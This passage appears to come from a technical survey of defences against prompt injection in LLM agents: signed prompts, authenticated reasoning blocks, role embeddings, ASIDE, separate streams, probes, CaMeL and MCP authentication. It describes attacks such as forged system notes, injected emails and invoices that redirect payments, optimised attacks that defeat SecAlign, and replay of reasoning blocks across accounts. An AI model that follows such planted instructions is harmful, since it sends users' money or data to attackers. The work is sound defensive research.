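Peh reports that fencing cut successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 260 out of 300 to none. The models rated restaurant reviews, some of which ended with a false system note dictating a rating. The fenced prompts also began with rules telling the model never to follow instructions in untrusted text. The models didn't check any signatures, so the drop measures how well they followed those rules against one style of attack. The same tags and rules without signatures might have worked just as well, but Peh didn't test that.

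Peh tested the cryptography itself only once, using a review that contained a forged "trusted" fence, and the gateway rejected the prompt. Signing and checking took about 2 milliseconds per request, so the delay is no obstacle. Peh acknowledges that the sample was small and that written rules cannot replace training a model to respect fences.

The gateway also rejects only text that it recognises as a fence, so a rough imitation might pass through as ordinary content and still mislead the model, as imitation role markers did in experiments by Edelman and colleagues.

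An application that assembles the whole prompt itself could block forged fences without keys by escaping the angle brackets in untrusted text. Signatures are more useful when text passes through several systems first. For example, a company might label a document when storing it and use it in a prompt months later, and the gateway could then confirm that nobody had changed the text or the label.

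A2AS, a security framework for AI agents with contributors from AWS, Google, Meta and other companies, includes "authenticated prompts". *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that hashes a piece of text with its origin and other details, then writes the hash into the tags around the text. Software checks the hash before the model processes the text. The developer chooses what happens if the check fails; for example, the software could reject the prompt and log the request.

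Neelou and colleagues don't say whether there is a key or who would hold it. They compare the mechanism to keyed codes for web requests, but a plain hash involves no secret, so an attacker who knew how it was computed could produce a valid hash. They report no measurements.

Their own examples show how little a reader can learn about content from its valid hash. In one, a tool result with a hash contains an email with instructions for the assistant to forward messages to an attacker. In another, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. The hashes in that example only provide a record for later investigation, and the surest protection is a separate certificate that limits the agent to reading, because code enforces that limit.

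### Signed prompts with a history

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) moved the check to the point where an agent uses a tool. When a user asks an agent to analyse sales data, the agent's software creates a root prompt. Each further step, such as searching a report for revenue figures, becomes a derived prompt that records the prompt it came from and the root. The agent signs each one with its private key. Before a tool runs, an enforcement point looks up the agent's public key, verifies the signature and denies the call if the check fails.

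Each prompt also includes a policy with a set of allowed resources, *A*, and a set of denied ones, *D*. The policy for a derived prompt combines those of its parent, the tool and the organisation:

*A*(new) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(new) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

A step can therefore use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none denies it. Permissions can shrink from one step to the next but can't grow. If the root prompt denies access to credential files, a malicious document may still lead the agent to request one, but the enforcement point will block the request, no matter how many harmless steps came first.

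The agent holds the signing key, so an agent compromised by an injection will sign the attacker's request too. That signature is valid, so only the policy can block the request. The signatures prevent anyone from loosening the policy unnoticed. Rajagopalan and Rao state that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has, and they call writing good policies the biggest limitation. They also offer an optional check in which a language model scores how far a step has drifted from the user's original request, but this again relies on a model's judgement.

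The scheme protects the agent's stored history with a chain of hashes. After each tool call, the software computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the call, and the result. If someone later inserts a false message, the hashes no longer match. Each call also carries a sequence number, so an attacker can't reuse an old call. But when an authorised tool fetches a hostile web page, the page is recorded like any other tool result and the chain stays valid.

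Rajagopalan and Rao claim to have detected 100% of attacks with no false alarms. They describe one representative attack for each of six categories and leave the full evaluation to later appendices, so the figure is weak evidence. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the implementation extends.

| Proposal | Who holds the key | What it covers | What checks it | If the check fails |
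|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suo | The encoder and the model share a secret word | Sensitive commands | The model | The model outputs an invalid command |
| Peh | The application | Each part of the prompt and its labels | A gateway before the model | The gateway rejects the whole prompt |
| Neelou and colleagues | Not specified | Each input and its origin | Software before the model | The developer decides |
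| Rajagopalan and Rao | The agent | Each prompt, its parent and its policy | An enforcement point before each tool | The tool doesn't run |

### One payment, checked two ways

Suppose Dana wants an AI assistant to pay her plumber. Her banking app turns the request into fixed fields: the plumber's saved account, a maximum of $400, today's date as the deadline, and a number that makes the request valid only once. Her phone signs these fields with a key that the assistant can't use.

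The assistant opens the plumber's web page to find the amount due. The page is unsigned, and an attacker has altered it. It gives the correct amount, $380, but an added paragraph in the style of Dana's messages says the plumber has a new bank account. The assistant proposes to pay the $380 into that account.

In the first version, the application verifies Dana's signature and correctly labels her request "verified" and the page "unverified". The model then decides whether to act on the passage about the new account, and the page's wording can influence that decision. The model may well refuse, as the models in Peh's test did, but different wording might succeed.

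In the second version, a small program acts as a gate in front of the payment tool, much like the enforcement point in Rajagopalan and Rao's design:

1. It verifies the signature on Dana's request with her public key.
2. It checks that the request hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
3. It compares the account and amount in the proposed payment with the signed fields.
4. It makes the payment if everything matches. Otherwise it refuses, or asks Dana.

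| Proposed payment | If the model reads the labels | If the gate compares the fields |
|---|---|---|
| $380 to the saved account | Probably goes through | Goes through |
| $380 to the account on the page | Depends on the model and the wording | Refused |
| A second $380 to the saved account | Depends on the model and the wording | Refused |
| $399 to the saved account, because the page overstates the bill | Probably goes through | Goes through |

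The gate doesn't take the web page as input, so no wording on the page can change its output. It can't detect that the last payment is too high, but Dana's limit caps the loss, and the money goes to the plumber.

This works only because the app fixed the fields before the assistant read the page. If the assistant had filled them in afterward, the gate would be useless. If Dana had signed the sentence "pay whatever the plumber's page says", her signature would be just as valid, but the gate would have no fixed fields to compare. For an open-ended task such as planning a trip, nobody can list every permitted action in advance, which is one reason researchers have turned to capability-based isolation, where software tracks the source of each value.

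### Signed reasoning in commercial systems

AI companies already authenticate one part of a conversation, the model's earlier reasoning. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that each block of reasoning from the company's API (the interface through which applications use its models) has a signature field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The application sends the block back unchanged with its next request, and the API uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block. While Claude is using tools, the application must return these blocks and can't edit or reorder them.

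Anthropic both creates and checks the signatures, so it can enforce the rule without waiting for anyone else to publish anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and found no sign of an actual digital signature. The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key both to hide the text and to detect any change to it. This method is enough when only the provider needs to check the blocks.

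Green also found that the API rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in the wrong place. Blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI still worked in a different conversation, and even in a different account. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a number in one account, and the number appeared in a new conversation in another account. The providers verified who produced the block but not where it belonged, much like a mail server that accepts a replayed DKIM signature. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) proposed tying each block to the user's account and what came just before it in the conversation.

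Anthropic now does something similar on its newer models. According to its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, a reasoning block is valid only if the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are unchanged. If any of them has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and the model answers without it. Some models' blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

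A help article with the same title, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, says the rule is meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the conversation that precedes a block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

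The rule doesn't stop prompt injection and wasn't designed to. If an agent reads a hostile web page, the page becomes part of the history that must stay the same. The rule also makes cleanup harder, because Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to remove every later reasoning block as well, so the model loses that reasoning.

Honest applications can also fail the check, for example when they shorten a long conversation by summarising its early messages. Mailing lists break DKIM signatures in much the same way. Anthropic solves this by offering a summarising service, so the company that checks the history also changes it.

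Google's check is looser. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of the model's reasoning, which Gemini 3 attaches to its function calls (requests to use a tool). In its example, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. Gemini requests the flight status. When the application returns the result, it must include the original request with its signature, or the API rejects the whole message with an error. The same applies to the taxi booking.

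The API doesn't check function calls from before the user's latest message, and it doesn't require signatures on plain text. Google also publishes two dummy values that skip the check, for conversations that include function calls Gemini didn't make. Google strongly discourages adding such calls, but developers may need to when they move a conversation from another company's model. The requirement helps preserve the model's reasoning, but it can't prove that Gemini wrote a particular function call, because anyone can look up the dummy values.

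Signature checking can still reject legitimate traffic. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user describes an agent that saved its conversations in a database. The software that saved them seemed to strip out the signatures, and the API then rejected the reloaded conversations.

### Replies the model never wrote

These checks cover the model's reasoning and some of its function calls. The ordinary text of its earlier replies is easier to fake. Anthropic's API keeps no record of a conversation by default, so the application sends the full history with every request. Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant messages themselves.

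Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* encouraged developers to write the beginning of Claude's next reply, for instance to make it use a particular format. Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that do this.

The rule that ties reasoning to the earlier conversation doesn't expose every invented reply. Changing an old reply invalidates the reasoning blocks after it, but outside tool use, Anthropic lets applications leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. An invented reply without a reasoning block therefore looks the same as a genuine one whose block the application left out. Email receivers have the same difficulty with unsigned messages.

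The developer of an application is usually entitled to write these messages. But if the application stores the conversation in the user's browser and accepts whatever the browser sends back, a user could forge Claude's earlier replies or even the developer's messages. Green warns of a related risk that users who can insert structured data into a chat might add reasoning blocks from elsewhere. The application can prevent such tampering by keeping the history on its own server, or by attaching a keyed code to the history before sending it to the browser and checking the code when the history comes back.

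Alternatively, the AI provider can store the conversation, and the application then sends only the new message and a conversation identifier. If the provider accepts nothing else, nobody can rewrite the earlier replies, and no signature is necessary. But the provider has to keep the data, which some customers don't want. Green mentions zero-retention services and applications that manage their own conversations as reasons why providers send encrypted reasoning to the customer. Stored history also preserves the text of a hostile web page along with the user's requests.

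### Forwarded, summarised and translated text

A genuine sender can pass on hostile text without noticing it. Suppose Dana copies a stranger's email into a message, asks her assistant to deal with it, and signs the whole message. Her signature also covers any instructions in the email. Her app could mark the copied part as a quotation before signing, but it would have to know which part she had copied, and the model would still have to treat the quotation as information rather than instructions. Signed robocalls raise a similar problem.

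Summaries and translations break signatures even when everyone is honest. If a company signs its twenty-page expenses policy and an agent condenses it into a paragraph, the company's signature can't verify the paragraph, because the text is different. A recipe for undoing the changes, as in DKIM2, wouldn't help, because nobody can reconstruct twenty pages from a summary.

The agent could send the signed original along with the summary, or sign the summary and include a link to the original, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design. The recipient could then confirm which document the agent had started from. A person or another model would still have to compare the two to find out whether the summary is accurate. The agent's signature on the summary would be valid even if a hostile web page had influenced the agent while it was writing.

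The payment gate avoids this problem because it reads Dana's signed fields directly and ignores any summary of them. An expenses policy written in prose has no such fields, so someone would first have to turn its rules into a form a program can check.

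## Building role separation into the model and the system around it

A program can check the fields of a payment, but most requests and documents are prose, and a language model has to read them and decide what to do. So researchers have tried to make models better at separating a user's instructions from a stranger's text. The smallest change is extra training. Larger changes label every token with its role, give each role its own input stream, or prevent the model that reads untrusted text from making decisions about tools.

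### Training a model to respect roles

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy began in 2024 as a training method. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues built examples of conflicts between a more trusted message and a less trusted one, and trained a model to follow the more trusted message.

StruQ and SecAlign apply this idea to applications that combine an instruction, such as "summarise this", with data, such as an email. Both mark the data with reserved tokens and filter those tokens out of untrusted text. StruQ starts with a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and trains it on data containing planted instructions, paired with answers that ignore them. SecAlign starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it to prefer answers that obey the genuine instruction over answers that obey the planted one.

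Both methods cut the success of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), by Pandya, Labunets and colleagues. In a harder test, a computer searches for the attack's wording, using the model's weights to measure progress. The standard search succeeded against StruQ in about 60% of cases and against SecAlign in almost none. A search that Pandya and colleagues designed around the models' attention mechanism succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on Mistral and 57% on Llama-3. Their attacker could add up to 25 tokens, compared with 20 in SecAlign's original evaluation.

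This is a worst case, because the attacker needs the model's weights and the full prompt, and Pandya and colleagues concede that knowing the full prompt is often unrealistic. Still, a defence that had looked nearly perfect failed more than half the time against an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence they target, also get past other published defences against prompt injection.

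Training can also teach a model to recognise attacks instead of roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples based on OpenAI's method. They gave the model rules about which requests to refuse, then added a sentence telling it to ignore them. The system message has the authority to lift those rules, but a user does not.

| Share of requests refused | Override in the user's message | Override in the system message |
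|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model refused almost every time, no matter who had written the sentence, so it had become less sensitive to roles than the original. A benchmark that puts attacks only in user messages would have missed this. The researchers had to reconstruct the training data, so OpenAI's own models may behave differently.

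### Gaps in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that a model learns instead of learning to distinguish roles. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as an instruction, but the correct reply treated it as data. When they swapped the system and user messages, the replies stayed largely the same. The model had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

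Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of attacks the model resisted in one test from 33% to 96%. But the model then relied on another shortcut, obeying whatever came first. When the researchers put a few general sentences ahead of the important instruction, its accuracy on a simple password check under attack dropped from 100% to below 50%.

Instead of patching each shortcut with more examples, they made the boundary between roles easier to detect. A transformer receives a position number for each token, which normally rises by one each time. If the last system token has number *k*, Wang and colleagues gave the first user token the number

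*k* + 1 + *d*

with *d* set to 256 or 512. If the system message ends at position 8 and *d* is 512, for example, the user's message starts at 521. Within each message, the numbers still rise by one.

The model needs fine-tuning to adapt to the gap. Without any swapped examples, the gap raised Llama-3-8B's rate of resisting system prompt extraction from 33% to 62%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 70% to 92%. On one easier set of attacks, Llama did slightly worse with the gap (85% instead of 90%). Its accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% or 97%, depending on the gap, compared with 98% after the same training without one. The attacks came from online games whose players didn't know about the gap, so the results don't show how well it would resist someone trying to defeat it.

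### A role label on every token

A position gap marks only the boundary between two messages. A more direct approach adds the role to each token's vector. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE), computed the model's input for each token as

*E*(token) + *S*(role)

Here *E* is the usual table of token vectors, and *S* is a small new table with one vector each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The model learns these vectors, which other researchers call role embeddings, during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues report that ISE increased the average share of failed attacks by up to 15.75 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another, while general instruction-following stayed the same or improved.

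The label might fade as the text passes through the model's layers. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (AIR), therefore added a separate role vector at every layer. This adds about 400,000 parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.005% of the total. They compared it with ISE and ordinary markers, using both StruQ's style of training (example answers) and SecAlign's (preferences between answers).

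| Success rate of a computer-optimised attack | Markers only | Label at the input (ISE) | Label at every layer (AIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, example answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preferences | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, example answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferences | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, example answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
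| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against every version in the table, so they couldn't have revealed these differences. A label at the input helped the two larger models but made the smallest one more vulnerable. Labelling every layer worked best in every case. It usually did little harm to answer quality, and the largest loss was 4.2%, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on example answers.

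The attack in the table is a version of the standard search that had failed against SecAlign before Pandya and colleagues designed a better attack. Kariyappa and Suh allowed it 100 tokens, which was enough for it to succeed 13% to 32% of the time against models trained in SecAlign's style. AIR's low figures could also rise under an attack designed for it. Kariyappa and Suh don't claim a formal guarantee, and they tested only single exchanges, not agents or long conversations.

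ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, rotates vectors instead of adding to them. A token in an instruction keeps its usual vector. If the same token appears in data, the software first applies

*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) = (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

This turns each pair of numbers by 90 degrees. For instance, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation gives every word two clearly different forms without adding parameters for the model to learn. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

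An operator can add the rotation to an existing model but then has to fine-tune it. Zverev and colleagues did this with ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Across six models, injections hidden in text succeeded an average of 14.7% of the time in models that had only markers and 4.9% in models with ASIDE. On StruQ's benchmark, ASIDE lowered the average from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. The models' general ability changed little, except that Mistral did worse on one of two measures. ISE gave no average improvement on StruQ's benchmark in this comparison, so Wu and colleagues' gains seem to depend on the training set-up. All these benchmarks use fixed attacks that aren't adapted to ASIDE.

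### Why a model can ignore a label that nobody can forge

An attacker can't write a per-token label because it never exists as text. In ASIDE, the application splits its input into pieces and records whether each is an instruction or data. Alongside the list of token numbers, the software keeps a second list with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. If the application marks everything it fetches as data, no wording on a web page can turn a 1 into a 0.

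But the model may still give the label little weight. In the simplified formula for how a network infers the speaker, *z* = (1 − *w*)·*C* + *w*·*r*, the label guarantees that the role *r* is correct, but training determines its weight *w*. For the web page in the earlier example (*C* = 1.1, *r* = −1), the network gets the role right only if *w* is above about 0.52. Ordinary training conversations do as little to raise *w* for labels as they do for markers.

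Measurements inside the models support this. Zverev and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ISE, the probe was always right at the first layer, but its accuracy fell in later layers to about that of a model without labels. With ASIDE, its accuracy stayed higher at every later layer. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to instructions. In a model with only markers, 39% of the tokens in planted instructions activated it, compared with 15% under ASIDE.

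The rotation did affect behaviour, since the model followed planted instructions almost twice as often when the researchers gave them the unrotated vectors. But even with the rotation, the model sometimes obeyed text in which every token was labelled as data.

### Separate input streams

A more radical design, described in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single sequence with parallel streams for the system, the user and the model, like columns in a table. At each step, the model reads the next token from every input stream and can write one token in every output stream. It no longer needs markers to show where one speaker stops and another starts. It can also begin to answer while the user is still typing, which was the main reason for the design.

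The model can use the earlier tokens in all streams to predict the next token in any one of them. It distinguishes the streams by adding a learned vector for the stream to each token, much as ISE does, and by numbering the positions in each stream separately.

Su and colleagues took models that had no instruction training and fine-tuned two versions of each on the same examples, arranged in one stream for one version and in several for the other. They used no attacks in training.

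| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in data (StruQ) | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Gaining access without the code (Tensor Trust) | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Extracting a password (Gandalf) | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Separate streams made a large difference against planted instructions but almost none against attempts to extract a password. The tests always put the attacker's text in the user's stream, even when it represented outside data, so they don't show how well a separate stream for tool results would work.

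The design did little harm to the models' abilities. Instruction-following was about the same on Qwen2.5-7B and better on Qwen3-4B. In separate reasoning tests, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on school-level maths problems and rose by about three points on harder ones. But these were small models with little training, and a company that adopted the design would have to convert its training data. Conversations where several parties talk at once are scarce, so Su and colleagues had other language models write them.

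Separate telephone signalling kept callers' audio away from the equipment that controlled calls. A separate stream identifies untrusted text, but that text still reaches the part of the system that makes decisions. Su and colleagues suggest one-way links between streams as a refinement, but haven't tested them.

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues pointed out that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams had reported better resistance to prompt injection without testing forged role markers. This is a serious omission, since an unforgeable label should help most against forged markers. Kariyappa and Suh did test a similar attack, the completion attack, which adds a made-up answer before the attacker's instruction, as if the original task were finished. It succeeded at most 1% of the time against their trained models, but it is much simpler than the forged conversations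 that fooled commercial models in Edelman and colleagues' tests. ASIDE would rotate an imitation marker in a web page but not the genuine markers, which should make the imitation less convincing. However, Edelman and colleagues' remark doesn't mention ASIDE, and the benchmarks that Zverev and colleagues used weren't designed to test this.

### Comparing the true role with the one the model perceives

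An operator can also leave the model unchanged and look for misread roles by comparing the model's internal activity with the server's record of which messages came from a tool. If the activity suggests that part of a tool result came from the user, that part is probably an imitation of a user message. DMARC's alignment test is a similar comparison.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had written a passage. This detected every injection in the test until they added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

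Linear probes worked better. They were trained on artificial conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, so the wording gave no clue to the role. The probe scores each token in a tool result for how little it resembles tool output. The detector uses the highest score, so an attacker can't lower it by surrounding an injection with harmless text.

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections that had succeeded at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms. They also caught every injection that had got past the direct question. Although the probes were trained without any attacks, they did better than probes trained on real injections, and they need little extra computing.

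The clean test set contained about 2,150 runs and produced no false alarms. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, a service with a million such runs a day could have up to about 1,400 false alarms daily.

The probes can detect only text that impersonates a role. If an email openly asks the assistant to forward an invoice and the assistant does so, the model has identified the source correctly and there is no impersonation for the probes to detect. Edelman and colleagues report no attack optimised against the probes, so their results aren't comparable with SecAlign's under Pandya and colleagues' attack. Only the provider can run the probes on a commercial model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which Edelman and colleagues cite, describes using linear probes to flag injected instructions.

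### Isolation outside the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which assumes that untrusted text may fool any model that reads it, and limits what the attacker can gain. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

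1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the address and the name, a second model reads the notes and returns them. This model can't use any tools.
3. The software records where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
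4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks a security policy. The policy might say, for example, that a document can go only to people who already have access to it. If the check fails, the software refuses or asks the user.

The program fixes the control flow (which tools run and in what order) before any model reads the notes, so an instruction planted in the notes can't add a step. It can still corrupt a value, such as by making the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In that case, the policy can use the records from step 3 to stop the email, because the owner of that address has no right to the document.

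The gate in front of Dana's payment tool worked in much the same way, but her banking app needed the required payment fields defined in advance. CaMeL's planning model writes a new program for each request, so CaMeL covers many more tasks. It also works with existing models without retraining.

With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In return, an attacker can't add a tool call to the program by finding better wording, because the software that runs the program doesn't interpret the text in the notes. This is a much firmer basis for security than a model's training, provided that the policies are right.

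CaMeL works least well on tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next step. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email, the planner can't write the program without reading the list, and reading it would expose the planner to any instructions an attacker put in it. The planner may also write a program that fails because a tool returns its results in an unexpected form.

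The system doesn't check whether information is true, either. If a hotel's web page contains false reviews, the second model can include them in a summary, and no policy about tools will prevent this. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the user may get so many approval requests that granting them becomes a habit.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft took a related approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, labels information by how trustworthy and confidential it is and enforces rules about where it may go. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL or FIDES. ASIDE could make the model that reads the meeting notes less likely to return the wrong address, and the software around it would still check where the document was going.

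## Who would have to upgrade, and where the comparison with protocols breaks

A company could train a model on role labels and surround it with software that tracks where each value came from. But the company that trains a model often doesn't run it, and the company that runs it often doesn't write the application or the tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent AI agents, shows how control is divided. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents. HubSpot coordinates the agents' work, but it uses OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. None of the companies has much control over external tools.

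### What each party would change

The costs in this table are kinds of work, not prices.

| Party | What it would change | What it would pay | Who would benefit | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow role labels, or label every token | Training, testing and perhaps some loss of ability | Everyone who builds on the model | Imitated roles keep working even with a safe tokenizer |
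| Hosted API provider | Encode untrusted text separately and look for misread roles | Engineering and a little computing | Its customers and their users | Every application on the service inherits the weakness |
| Open-weight publisher | Ship a tokenizer configuration that treats typed markers as text | A small correction, plus testing | People who download the model | Each new copy has the unsafe setting |
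| Repackager or fine-tuner | Copy the publisher's corrections and retest the model | Repeated testing | People who use its version | Old settings stay in circulation, and fine-tuning may weaken role training |
| Serving software | Tokenize each message's text separately from the template | Compatibility work for many model formats | Operators of all the models it runs | Typed markers can become reserved tokens |
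| Application framework | Keep strangers' text out of trusted roles and limit what tools can do | New templates and policies, and some failed tasks | The application's users | Strangers' text can get a genuine but wrong role |
| Tool server | Authenticate callers and mark which parts of a result come from third parties | A login system and a new result format | Its account holders, and the agents that read its results | Anyone can call the tools, and agents can't separate the server's words from a stranger's |
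| User | Check sensitive actions and keep pasted text separate from requests | Time and attention | The user | Pasted instructions may carry the user's authority |

Operators of serving software have a good reason to act alone, because encoding untrusted text separately makes an operator's own models harder to fool, whatever other operators do. In the threshold model of adoption, this is a private benefit, like the one that helped SSH spread.

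Tool servers have less reason to mark third-party text. If an email server labelled every message body as third-party text, this would mainly protect the agents that read the mail, and it would help no one until those agents understood the label. Users can do the least, because they can't see how an application renders their words, and approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Some companies still leave security largely to their customers. According to the Index, seven of 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but no way of containing an agent that goes wrong.

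### One company, or a chain of strangers

A hosted provider controls the template, the tokenizer and the model. Applications send it a list of messages and never see the rendered string, so the provider can release a model with a completely different format while its customers keep sending the same lists. It can also end old practices, as Anthropic did when its newer models stopped letting developers write the start of the model's reply. AT&T had similar control when it owned the equipment at both ends of a telephone line. But even a hosted provider can't correct an application that puts a stranger's email in the user field.

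No single party has this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a publisher corrects its configuration file after discovering that its tokenizer turns typed tool markers into reserved tokens.

1. A small company fine-tuned the model for customer service last year. Its copy still has the old file.
2. A hospital runs the small company's version on serving software that joins all the messages into one string before tokenizing them.
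3. A contractor wrote the hospital's application, which doesn't record which text came from patients' emails.

The correction doesn't reach the hospital until the small company copies it. Even then it does little, because the serving software can't distinguish the template's markers from typed ones, and the application hasn't identified the untrusted text. If protection requires all four parties (the publisher, the fine-tuner, the maker of the serving software and the contractor) to do their part, and each independently does so 70% of the time, only 24% (0.7⁴) of such deployments are safe. The 70% is made up, but at any plausible rate, the share of safe deployments falls quickly as more parties are required.

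The 400 popular chat models in Zhan and colleagues' census shared only 67 tokenizer configurations, so correcting a few of them could fix many future downloads. It wouldn't fix the copies people already have.

Fine-tuning can also undo the developer's work. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed AI models, and found that fine-tuning removes restrictions built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. Most of these mechanisms don't involve message roles, but the same reasoning applies to the hospital. A program that checks every outgoing payment or email would keep working whichever version of the model the hospital installed.

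### Logins for tool servers

Researchers can measure authentication more easily at the connections between agents and tools, because a scanner can try to connect. The most common standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers an agent a list of tools, such as one that searches a customer database, and runs the ones the agent requests. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support MCP.

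MCP's designers added authentication after launch, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The first version required none, because servers usually ran on the user's own computer. As companies put servers on the internet, a revision in March 2025 made OAuth 2.1 the required framework for authentication over the web. OAuth lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. Two more revisions that year strengthened the rules. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) still describes OAuth as optional under the specification. Both accounts can be right, because the specification can require OAuth for servers that authenticate users without requiring every server to do so.

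| Survey | Servers | Required no credential | Used OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.6% | 30.5% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 464 in one scan; 414 audited across four scans | 22.8% of the 464 | 8.2% of the 414 |

The remaining 29% of servers in the larger survey used fixed keys or tokens. The two studies searched for servers in different ways, which may explain why their figures differ so much. Padilla reports that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth and at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used other credentials.

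An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues found that most in a random selection were tests or demonstrations, though one let anybody query more than 5,000 customer records, including names and phone numbers. A login doesn't guarantee safety either, since the researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

Defaults seem to matter more than individual decisions. Padilla blames a common set-up command that produces a web server with no authentication. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found the opposite default in a small sample from June 2025. Of 56 reachable servers hosted by the company Smithery, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect properly. Only 10 of 20 servers hosted elsewhere required it. Smithery puts a shared login system in front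 of its customers' servers, so those customers didn't each have to decide whether to require authentication. Sohail acknowledges that careful operators may also have been more likely to choose Smithery.

The logins also made the servers harder to inspect. A tool's description can contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it, and automated scanners look for these. The scanners couldn't get past the logins, so Sohail could examine the tools of only seven of the 76 servers in the sample. A company that wants to check a server before connecting its agents may first need an account there.

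### Signed agent cards and signed web requests

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets an agent find other organisations' agents and give them tasks. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. The specification makes signing the card optional and recommends that clients check any signature they find, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for AI agents.

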